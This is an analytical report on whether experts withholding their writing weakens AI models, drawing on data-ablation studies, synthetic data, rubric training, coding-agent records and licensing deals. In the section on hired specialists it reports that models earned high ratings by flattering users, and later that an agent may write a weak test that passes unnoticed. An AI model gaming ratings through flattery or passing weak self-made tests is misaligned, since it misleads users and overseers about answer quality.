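Many of the remaining New York Times matches were articles that bloggers had copied. Medical Xpress republishes material from other sources, so a university's press release about a blood test, for example, also appeared on other health sites. Blocking Medical Xpress therefore removed little that was unique to it.

Stack Exchange's remaining matches, by contrast, came mostly from quotations that both pages had taken from somewhere else, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven". Other sites had generally not republished Stack Exchange answers. Developers who rely only on web crawls could therefore lose those answers more completely than they would lose a news story, although the network's data dumps still contain them.

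Excluding the news sites did remove some unique knowledge. The researchers used the AI model DeepSeek-R1 to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, the compliant model 27.5%, and the model without any news sites 27.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so all three had little of this knowledge. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles.

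### The medical gap

To look for losses in particular fields, Fan and colleagues used a method that needed less computation. They took a model partly trained on the compliant corpus and varied only the last stage of its training. One version continued with compliant pages alone, and each of the others also trained on pages from blocked sites in one field. The results show what a model gains when those pages are added late in training, which is not quite the same as what it loses when they are left out entirely.

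The medical group consisted of nine sites, including the health guides WebMD and Healthline and the journal publishers BioMed Central and JAMA Network. These scores come from models trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, the last 100 billion of which differed between versions.

| Blocked pages added | PubMedQA | Domain-specific questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
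| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of biomedical papers. The domain-specific questions cover claims about public health and science, and SciQ covers science from primary school to introductory university courses. Medical pages raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the domain-specific score by 2.4.

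Neither gain is much larger than the noise. PubMedQA's standard test has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is eight more correct answers. Adding news, or mathematics and science pages, changed that score by only 0.2 points, which makes the medical gain look more credible. But on the domain-specific questions, mathematics and science pages raised the score by 1.1 points, nearly half the medical gain. Each row comes from one training run, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

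The same comparison after 100 billion tokens gave a weaker result. Including medical pages lowered the PubMedQA score from 57.4 to 57.0 and raised the domain-specific score from 41.5 to 42.1. A model that answered "yes" to every PubMedQA question would score about 55%, so these models may have learned too little medicine for the extra pages to help. The gap on these two tests grew with longer training, but the gap across the wider set of factual questions became less prominent.

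The lack of a gap in mathematics and science is weak evidence that those fields are safe. The medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, while the mathematics and science sites, which included Stack Exchange, held only 1.4 billion. Fan and colleagues added each group in proportion to its natural share of a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens. At that rate, the last stage would have included roughly 220 million medical tokens and about 30 million on mathematics and science. Scores on SciQ were also around 90%, which left little room for improvement, and the benchmark tests recall more than reasoning. The researchers say their models were too small to test these subjects reliably.

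Results from a small model could understate or overstate the gap. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so they might gain more from a unique medical article. But they might also learn a fact from a single surviving copy, where a small model would need many. Only a similar experiment on larger models could show which effect is stronger.

The near-zero gap on general tests doesn't rule out a larger loss in medicine. If medical questions made up 5% of a test and a model lost 2.4 points on them, its overall score would fall by only 0.12 points.

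### Removing one source at a time

An older experiment found a larger loss in medicine. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) divided the Pile, a corpus with many specialist sources, into nine groups. The researchers trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus and nine others on the corpus with a different group removed each time. They then trained every model further on a set of general questions and tested it on questions from 27 datasets. The table shows some of the changes relative to the model trained on the whole corpus.

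| Group removed | Share of corpus | Biomedical questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.2 |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −4.8 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Other academic papers | 13% | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Legal text | 9% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.2 | −0.3 |

Removing PubMed hurt performance on biomedical questions about five times as much as on questions overall. The biomedical score was stable when most other groups were removed, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. But removing Common Crawl hurt biomedical performance nearly as much, which suggests that much medical knowledge comes from ordinary web pages.

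Other results from the experiment are harder to believe. Without PubMed, common-sense scores fell by 5.9, slightly more than biomedical scores did. Without the other academic papers, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2. The experiment also removed legal text but included no legal questions, so it can't show whether a model would lose legal knowledge.

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ran similar removals to choose data for models with under a billion parameters. The team left out one of seven sources at a time, including Stack Exchange, and measured how well each model predicted sample texts on code, mathematics and general knowledge. FineWeb-Edu mattered most in all three areas. Specialist sources mainly helped with their own subjects, although StarCoder, a collection of code, also helped with mathematics. The paper plots the Stack Exchange result but does not discuss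 it.

The sample texts came from many of the sources that were removed from the training data. A model that has never trained on Stack Exchange will predict the site's style less accurately, even if it can answer the same programming questions. Testing whether models answer questions correctly would give better evidence of lost expertise.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Stack Exchange matters for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which training documents most affected a model's answers, without retraining it. Stack Exchange, code and research papers were important for reasoning questions, whereas Wikipedia was important for factual ones. However, code was overrepresented both among documents that made the model's answers more likely and among those that made them less likely, so a source's influence does not measure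 how much the model would lose without it.

Tests of larger models, with 7 billion parameters, give clearer evidence about professional writing. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a study done with the National Library of Norway, compares models trained with and without copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers. The model trained with this material scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. It was also trained on about twice as many words, so quantity could account for some of the gain.

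To compare types of text, the team took the model trained without copyrighted material and trained it further on one type at a time. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Each version received the same amount of extra training, so the differences probably come from the text. The ranking of the three types is what one would expect from tests of facts and comprehension, though fiction did make the model's own writing more varied.

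The advantage of copyrighted text almost vanished when De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English. They suggest that a model already trained on enough text may gain little from more, or that Mistral's undisclosed corpus may already have contained similar material. In either case, starting from an existing model would help a developer after a withdrawal.

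### Rare knowledge

If copies protect common knowledge, a model should depend more on the original source for anything few people have copied. Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested this on commercial models in *Cloze Encounters*. They used Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer assembled for AI training. From each of 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, they took up to 100 short passages, hid a name in each passage and asked the models to supply it.

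Simply comparing books in Books3 with other books would be misleading, because popular books might be both more likely to be included and easier to recognise. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used a method called instrumental variables. Books3 contains many books from around 2013 but few from after 2018, so a book's year of publication predicts whether it is included. They estimated the effect of inclusion from that pattern alone.

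| Model | Average share of names correct | Gain from inclusion in Books3 | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 points | No detectable gain |

The gain was larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries from which a model could learn the same names. For books with more than 1,000 reviews, inclusion seemed to make the models worse, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. The method also assumes that a book's year has no other effect on the models' answers, but people have had less time to quote a book from 2022 online than one from 2013. The estimates changed little when the researchers adjusted for the number of reviews and ratings,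 though these are imperfect measures of how much people had written about a book.

Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in a hidden name tests memorisation, not the abilities people use a model for, such as summarising or translating. This is a convincing reason not to read the 21–23% figures as a general improvement. The test is more relevant to rare knowledge, because a programmer may also need the exact name of a function that appears in only one place. But remembering a character's name doesn't show that a model can use an expert's explanation to solve a problem.

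*Memorization* (2025) reports that models could also reproduce more of popular books word for word, probably because their text appears more often in the training data. A larger model may memorize much more of some books but hardly any more of others. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers could extract 1.07% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* from Llama 3.1 8B and 31.99% from the 70B version. For Ta-Nehisi Coates's *The Water Dancer*, the figure rose only from 0.63% to 0.91%.

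In *Stacked from One* (2026), models that continued their training without Books3 predicted later text less well than models that continued with it. The paper suggests that this is because books by expert writers are better organised and contain less noise. But the paper was developing a method for handling very long texts, and books are unusually long, so their length could also explain the result.

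### Recent knowledge

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also measured the effect of ageing data by training four models on versions of the web corpus C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The researchers then trained each model further on five tasks based on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers, and tested it on material from different years.

For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, each year of difference between the web corpus and the test lowered performance by an average of 0.41 points. The loss was 0.59 and 0.73 points on the two news tasks but only 0.23 on the scientific one. Performance fell more when the test material was newer than the corpus. Further training on task examples from the right year did not eliminate the loss, so a developer can't fully update an old model with a small amount of new material. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, lost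 only 0.08 points a year, perhaps because it had learned too little about any period.

The loss could be much greater for software, which changes faster than scientific vocabulary. Models trained after a programming library's release can learn from its code and official documentation, but they could miss the faults and workarounds that programmers discover while using it and once described on Stack Overflow. Tests based on news and tweets can't measure that loss. A better test would ask models about problems that appear in forum answers but not in the documentation.

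### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Developers have also trained models without any text whose owners have reserved their rights. *The Common Pile v0.1* compares a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on its openly licensed text with models of the same size trained on existing corpora, using 28 billion tokens for each. The open model did better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, than the model trained on FineWeb, but significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense.

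The same pattern appeared in a larger model, Comma, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It beat earlier models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. It was weaker at predicting how everyday situations continue. Other research links that ability to blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which rarely carry an open licence.

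These models lost more in everyday subjects than in expert ones because experts publish an unusual amount under open licences. The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange, openly licensed medical papers, a large amount of code and 40 million pages of American court decisions. A developer can therefore leave out most of the ordinary web and still train a model that does well on expert tests. We cannot infer from these models what would happen if experts withdrew their work, since that work made up much of the corpus.

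Comma is also far behind models with larger training budgets, such as Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most tests. Training a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens required repeating some sources up to 16 times, many more than the researchers thought ideal. Openly licensed expert text may be good enough for a small model but run out before a large one has finished training.

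### When a loss would be selective

These experiments suggest that a loss in one field is more likely when few sources hold the knowledge, because a small number of people or publishers can then remove it, and when other sites rarely republish it. A loss is also more likely when the facts change quickly, which makes old copies less useful, and when a computer can't check the answers, which makes it harder for developers to produce reliable replacements. Programming, medicine and law each meet some of these conditions.

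| Condition | Programming | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sources | Mainly for new or little-used software | In part | For commentary, but not for American court decisions |
| Little republication | For forum answers, apart from the data dumps | For some research, but not for health news | For commentary |
| Fast-changing facts | Yes | In some specialities | Yes, but governments publish the changes |
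| No automatic check | Seldom | Usually | Usually |

Programming fits the first three conditions best when software is new, but a computer can check many answers to programming questions. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models could score surprisingly well on competition mathematics and programming after training only on worked questions and answers, with no earlier training on a general corpus. Competition problems are self-contained, so this doesn't show that such models could answer questions about an undocumented fault in a particular program. A lasting loss in programming would probably be limited to practical knowledge, such as knowledge of these faults.

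The evidence of selective loss is strongest in medicine, and it comes from both the blocked health sites and the removal of PubMed. But health news is widely copied and many research papers are openly licensed, so a complete loss is unlikely. The greatest risk is in small specialities where a few journals or clinicians publish most of the useful detail.

Law is harder to judge because none of these experiments removed legal text and then tested models on law. Primary legal sources are hard to withdraw, at least in the United States. *SILO Language Models* (2023) counted 27.1 billion tokens of legal text in the public domain, compared with 1.2 billion for science and 0.2 billion for news. Expert commentary is easier to withdraw, and a model that had every court decision but no recent commentary might quote the law accurately and still misjudge how lawyers apply it.

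No experiment has tested an actual expert protest. The closest case comes from Norway, where publishers rather than individual experts withdrew their material. The Norwegian team had planned to release its models trained without copyrighted books and newspapers, because it had permission to share everything in that corpus. After seeing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new interpretation of their agreements. The team removed the affected newspapers, about 1 billion of the corpus's 40 billion words, and trained the models again. De la Rosa and colleagues report that the new models performed about as well as the old ones.

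That withdrawal removed only 2.5% of the words, and the tests covered Norwegian in general, not the subjects of the missing articles. To test the effect of an expert protest, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the protesters' posts, then compare the two versions on subjects where the protesters had written most of the answers. For the Stack Overflow deletions of 2024, the two training sets would hardly differ, because so little of the deleted text was lost.

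## Can AI developers replace what experts withhold?

AI developers can replace much of what experts withhold, especially where a computer can check the answers. But the replacements cost money, whereas forum posts were free, and most still need experts, who either work under contract or reveal their methods while using an AI tool. Developers usually keep this material private, so their models may recover knowledge that the public has lost.

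| Substitute | Main cost | What it restores best | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired specialists | Wages | Accuracy, novelty, freshness | Subjects nobody thinks to commission |
| Users' conversations | Running a cheap or free chatbot | Freshness, variety | Accuracy |
| Coding-agent records | Subsidised subscriptions | Freshness and rare problems in software | Most fields outside software |
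| Synthetic data | Computing power | Variety | Facts missing from its sources |
| Checkable tasks | Computing power and building the tests | Accuracy, novelty | Work with no clear right answer |

### Hired specialists

When chatbots were new, developers mainly paid people to rate the chatbots' answers. They trained a second model to predict the ratings and used its predictions to reward the chatbot during training. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature from The Verge, explains why this was not enough for expert work. Models could earn high ratings with tricks such as praising the user's point, and ratings from experts often led to answers that only sounded more expert.

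Developers now also pay specialists to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI released a medical test that includes such rubrics. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, the criteria include advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. During training, a model answers such questions many times. A grading program, usually another AI model, scores each answer against the rubric, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

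People in the industry say that specialists often spend ten hours or more on one rubric, and that developers order tens or hundreds of thousands for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours to write, or $100 million in wages at an illustrative $100 an hour. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that AI companies spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

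The business of supplying specialists to AI developers grew quickly in 2026. Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to company financial documents reported by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose models. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, passed $150 million in annualized revenue from AI training in November 2025. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that this figure later rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

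In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and wrote that more than five million experts in its network were being paid to train models. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That would be roughly $410 million in the first half of the year, or an average of $82 for each of the five million, so few of them can be earning much.

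Hired specialists can supply accurate, new and up-to-date material, but only on subjects that customers order. Vendors told The Verge that demand is greatest where the work is valuable and the results are easy to check. Software engineering is most in demand, followed by finance and consulting. One vendor had also received a request for woodworking.

A forum can cover problems that an AI company doesn't know about and so can't commission answers to. For example, a programmer who runs into an undocumented fault asks about it, and someone who has met the same fault replies.

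### Conversations with users

When people ask a chatbot instead of a forum, its developer may be able to train on their questions and corrections. These conversations cover what people currently need help with. The developer pays for them by running the service, often at a loss.

AI developers can use chatbot conversations to replace a forum's questions more easily than its answers. When someone asks about an obscure error on Stack Overflow, a person who has solved it may reply, whereas a chatbot's answer can draw only on the model's training and what it can look up, unless the user happens to be an expert and corrects it.

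The developer also has trouble telling which answers were right. In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Vincent (2026) points out that few people rate a chatbot's answers, and that a user who leaves may have solved the problem or given up. On Stack Overflow, votes, comments and accepted answers help show which solutions worked.

### Records from coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that read a programmer's files, write code and run it. They give AI developers much richer records than chatbots do. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a payment system. The agent changes the code, but a test fails. The programmer explains that the payment library changed in its latest version, the agent tries again, and the test passes. The transcript contains the problem, a failed attempt, an expert's correction and some evidence that the final version works. A forum answer would usually contain only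 the final version.

Vincent argues that this testing is one reason agents have improved so much. Users don't have to rate anything, because their continued work shows what is wrong. Vincent calls the essay speculative, since outsiders can't see how companies use the transcripts, and acknowledges that an agent may write a bad test that the user never looks at, in which case a passing test proves little.

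In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code let individual users choose whether to allow training on their data, which the company could keep for five years if they agreed and kept for 30 days if they refused. OpenAI's Codex offered a similar choice. Vincent found no major coding agent that let individual users delete a single transcript, and suggested that companies might be keeping subscriptions cheap partly in exchange for data.

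For software, these records restore much of what a forum used to provide, including coverage of problems with new or little-used tools. Other professions leave fewer records of this kind, but companies have started to collect them. In *Automation's appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale observes that written accounts of expert work tend to be incomplete and produced after the event, and suggests collecting records directly from the software experts use. OOAK sells AI developers real business records for training agents, and says its annualized revenue has passed $100 million (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*).

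### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is material that an AI model generates for training. A model can rewrite existing text in a more useful form. For example, the Olmo team used one to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. A model can also invent problems and try to solve them. The main cost is computing power, so a developer can produce billions of tokens without hiring anyone to write them.

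Although synthetic data can make a corpus more varied by turning one good explanation into many kinds of exercise, it can't supply a fact missing from both the model and its sources. A model could write a thousand questions about a programming library released last week, but it would have to read the documentation or run the library to answer them reliably.

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, a progressive loss of quality when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a particular side effect of a drug, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 pages to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If that happens, later generations cannot recover the fact. The models' errors also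 build up from one generation to the next.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation.

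Later work showed how much depends on whether synthetic data replaces human data or joins it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the two policies mathematically for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data. If c is the error of a first model trained on real data, the error of the nth model is

c × n

when each new dataset replaces the last, and

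c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when the datasets accumulate. The tenth model's error is therefore 10c under replacement but only about 1.55c under accumulation, and under accumulation it never exceeds about 1.64c. Experiments with small language models, image models and models of molecules gave similar results.

Developers have little reason to throw away the human-written text they already have, so experts leaving public sites need not cause model collapse. But if experts stop writing about new drugs or new software, keeping the old text won't supply the missing information.

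### Tasks that a computer can check

A developer can also train a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result. If 3 of 100 attempts to repair some code pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to use the approaches behind those three. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 became much better at mathematics and programming this way, starting from a set of problems and a few worked examples.

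This method restores accuracy if the check is sound, and the model may find solutions that no expert has published. It can also keep a model up to date with software, because running a new library shows how it behaves, so developers need fewer forum posts about faults they can reproduce. A fault that occurs only on one company's servers is harder to handle this way, because the developer first has to recreate the conditions on those servers.

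Companies are building simulated workplaces to train models on longer tasks. Deeptune, which Mercor acquired in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Even a simple task needs several checks, because a test that confirms only that an email arrived would pass a model that sent the wrong message.

Many kinds of expert work have no reliable automatic check. Code can run and still be slow or badly organised, and no program can decide whether a legal brief suits the client and the judge. Developers use specialists' rubrics to try to extend the method to such work. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, told The Verge that the method works poorly when an answer has to balance conflicting values. A rubric can list those values, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

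### Better models while the forum emptied

By September 2026, Stack Overflow was receiving fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, yet AI models had kept improving at expert work. They had also solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which has a million-dollar prize.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the calculations that arise in theoretical physics research. Specialists contributed 50 problems whose answers were not public. They estimated that a world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and that someone in a neighbouring speciality would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

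Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. To solve it, an agent has to find or remember the paper, change the equations and write a program that solves them without failing at the end points. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

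The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the contributors, they found that the experts' solutions contained errors and that Astra had been right. Answers from hired specialists therefore need checking too.

These results suggest that AI models in general do not need a steady supply of new forum posts. If they did, the near-disappearance of questions from the largest programming forum should have visibly affected them by now. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, because nobody knows how good the same models would have been if people had kept posting.

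### Why experts still matter

Physicists kept publishing, and large numbers of their papers remain freely available, so *TheoPhysEval* tests a field whose experts withdrew very little. The results suggest that models use those papers heavily. Without web search, Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 each still solved 46 problems, although many required formulas from the literature that the researchers had not supplied. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

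The same may be true of programming, because Stack Overflow's old answers remain in use. They will become less useful as software changes, but perhaps only slowly if models can learn what has changed by running code.

Spending on specialists is another sign that developers still need experts. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if AI companies were right about where their models were heading, the need for human data would fall as performance rose. So far, spending on that data has risen. Competition among the companies may explain the increase, but they are unlikely to pay this much for data they could easily do without.

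A physicist's expertise also includes more than calculation. Chandra and colleagues say that physicists first have to choose a worthwhile question and turn it into something they can calculate. If the problem is too hard, they may have to switch to a simpler one. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI agents don't change direction well and, when asked for new problems, tend to concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They haven't measured this and acknowledge that other physicists may have different experiences.

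### Who loses when knowledge becomes private

Suppose a programmer discovers how to work around a database fault. If the programmer posts the solution on Stack Overflow, anyone can find it, other programmers can correct it, and every AI developer can train on it. If it appears only in a coding agent's transcript, one company may learn from it, and users of another company's model may have to solve the problem again.

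Sites such as Wikipedia faced a related problem before chatbots existed. When Google began displaying Wikipedia's text in search results without credit, people worried that Wikipedia would lose the visitors from whom it recruits editors, which would damage a source Google relied on. Researchers call this the paradox of reuse. In February 2026, Vincent and Pham asked in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* why AI was still improving if it had weakened so many of its sources.

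Vincent and Pham distinguish how much knowledge people produce from where it ends up. Programmers may be solving more problems than ever, but the solutions increasingly go to AI companies' servers. Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Enclosure originally meant fencing off common land. AI companies keep the new data to themselves, but the public still gets much of the benefit because access to the models is cheap. Most people would probably find a coding agent more useful than a copy of Stack Exchange's archive.

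This benefit depends on decisions that the public doesn't control. A company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, whereas anyone who has downloaded the Stack Exchange archive can keep using it. Vincent and Pham imagine a company that drops its $200-a-month plan and instead offers a $100,000 one to employers who want to replace their staff.

Smaller AI developers lose more directly, because they now have to buy material they could once download. Some of them have relied on free text from sites such as Stack Exchange. A small developer can't spend $100 million on rubrics, and with few users it collects few transcripts. It still has some options, though. Foody says Mercor now also serves developers of open models, and that a company can adapt such a model with a fraction of the resources a leading laboratory needs.

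Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, had some of the weaker scores in *TheoPhysEval*, solving 27 and 21 of the 50 problems with web search. These scores show how large the gap between models can be, but not what causes it. Differences in size and computing power could account for much of the gap.

Researchers lose a source of evidence. Anyone could study Stack Overflow's decline because the archive was public, but only an AI company can study its own transcripts in full. Outsiders can't check whether its users are asking harder questions, or whether one user's correction has improved the answers others receive. Coding agents also store transcripts on users' machines, so Vincent suggests people could pool them. They would first have to remove passwords, private files and anything that belongs to an employer.

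The public may eventually have fewer experts to rely on. Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors can no longer give some of the problems in their collection to new researchers as a first chance at an original result. Students can still work through them as exercises. If beginners lose too many chances to produce original results, AI developers will also find it harder to hire specialists.

### Could paid experts strike more effectively?

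Paid experts have an advantage over volunteers who delete old posts, because the developer doesn't yet have the work the experts refuse to do. If a doctor refuses to write a rubric, the developer has no earlier copy to use and may have to delay a training run.

A strike would also cost the intermediaries money at once. Mercor's revenue averaged about $24 million a week in the first half of 2026, of which about $16 million went to contractors. If every contractor stopped work, Mercor would lose the $8 million a week it normally keeps to cover its costs and profit, but the contractors would lose twice as much. The AI developers could meanwhile turn to other suppliers. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, rival laboratories moved their business away so quickly that demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight.

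Intermediaries can also replace people or end their work with little notice. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* describes contractors who had expected a Mercor project for Meta to last until December and complained that the company had suddenly dropped thousands of people. They were analysing videos, and it is fairly easy to find replacements for that job. Specialists are scarcer, but their bargaining power may not last. Longreads' summary of a later feature by The Verge's Josh Dzieza describes an industry that extracts the expertise of one profession and then moves on to the next.

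Workers with a common employer have made some progress in organising. GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed about 1,400 people to rate answers for Google. It laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025, but others continued to organise with the Alphabet Workers Union (The Nation, 2025). Some of Meta's own staff in London also began organising, partly over monitoring and the training of AI models. One told Tech Policy Press (*Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push*) that they needed 500 people to sign up for the union to gain recognition. Independent contractors are in a weaker position. US federal labour law generally protects employees who strike, but not independent contractors.

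Users of AI tools can opt out of training or move to a competitor without losing pay. Vincent mentions QuitGPT, a 2026 boycott of OpenAI whose organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. The boycott was far larger than the Stack Overflow deletions, though it was not mainly about training data and most participants were probably not experts.

A strike by paid experts, like one by volunteers, would have the best chance of working in a small speciality, especially if the developer has a deadline. The experts would need to strike before handing over their work, because the developer can keep using their rubrics for as long as those remain useful, just as it can keep using old forum answers.

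## Would consent-based licensing keep experts contributing?

Consent-based licensing might keep some professionals contributing, but nobody has shown that it would keep volunteers. Such a licence lets developers train on material only under terms its makers have accepted. The largest deals for forum posts barely meet that definition, because the sites sold their users' work without asking each user or sharing the fees. Even if the sites had passed on all the money, most contributors would have received a few dollars a year.

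### What Reddit and Stack Overflow sold

Reddit sells both access to a live stream of public discussion and permission to train AI models on posts and comments, according to its draft prospectus for its 2024 stock-market listing. Customers can use the live stream for purposes such as market research or automated trading.

When Reddit publicly filed for its listing in February 2024, 404 Media reported that the company had signed licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over two to three years. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year of this. Reddit expected more than $66 million from licensing in 2024 (Tunguz, *Selling Data for AI May Be Publishers’ Salvation*). By the third quarter of 2026, its non-advertising revenue, which includes licensing, had reached $48 million, up from $43 million the quarter before (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*).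 That was still only about 5% of total revenue.

Stack Overflow discloses much less. AI laboratories pay it a blanket fee to train on public posts, but its chief executive would not name the customers or say how much they pay, according to *Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider* (2025). Sherwood News reported that the company's total revenue is about $115 million a year, most of which now comes from software for businesses.

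Neither site needed its contributors' permission for these deals. People who post on Reddit keep their copyright, but the user agreement gives the company a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. Stack Overflow's terms also let it reuse posts permanently. People who joined either site in 2010 legally consented to such terms, but their consent was hardly informed, because nobody was training chatbots until long afterwards.

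Contributors have received some indirect benefits. Reddit invited users and moderators to buy shares when it went public, and it runs a programme that lets users reward one another with money. Neither gives contributors a share of the licensing fees. Stack Overflow's chief executive told MLOps Community that AI laboratories must credit their sources and that the company gives back to the community by building new features.

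### What gives a licence its price

A developer has little reason to pay for a licence if it can lawfully get the same text for free. In the United States, whether it can depends largely on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. They consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal court rulings in California in 2025 left open whether AI companies need permission to train on books (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026, *Market Design for AI*). One court found that Anthropic's training was fair use for books it had bought, but not for books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The other ruled for Meta even though it had used pirated books, but warned that the authors suing it might have won with better evidence. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a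 book, to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement covered past conduct and did not license future training.

Forum contributors have less bargaining power than those authors. A developer can read a public post without going to a pirate site, and few people register their posts with the US Copyright Office, which American writers must do before they can sue for infringement. Reddit can't easily sue for infringement on its users' behalf, because they own the copyright. Its 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic relied on other claims, including breach of its terms of use.

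Reddit can charge more for licenses by making unlicensed copying harder. According to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026), Reddit announced in October 2026 that it would become a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop scraping. It will test the change outside the United States first. Visitors who follow a link from a search engine can still read that page, and Reddit will keep licensing its content.

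Reddit wants visitors and credit as well as money. In July 2026 it was debating whether to renew the Google deal because AI answers in search results were taking away its visitors, according to Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026). The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that Reddit's executives want chatbots to name Reddit as a source and send people to the site. Visitors matter to contributors too, since some may go on to ask or answer questions. But a chatbot that credits "Reddit" doesn't recognize the person who wrote the answer.

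### How the schemes differ

Most of the proposed alternatives leave the decision with the owner of a website, not the people who write on it.

| Scheme | Who decides | If nobody acts | Who is paid | How use is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform deal | Site owner | Posts are included | Site owner | Contract and access records |
| European opt-out | Rights-holder | Training is allowed | Nobody | Mainly by the developer itself |
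| Individual opt-in | Each contributor | Work is excluded | Contributor, if the terms provide for it | Contract |
| Collective licence | A society acting for its members | Usually excluded | Members | Reports to the society |
| Data cooperative | Members, singly or by vote | Work is excluded | Members or the cooperative | The cooperative controls access |
| CC signals | Holder of a collection | No request is made | Nobody directly | No built-in check |
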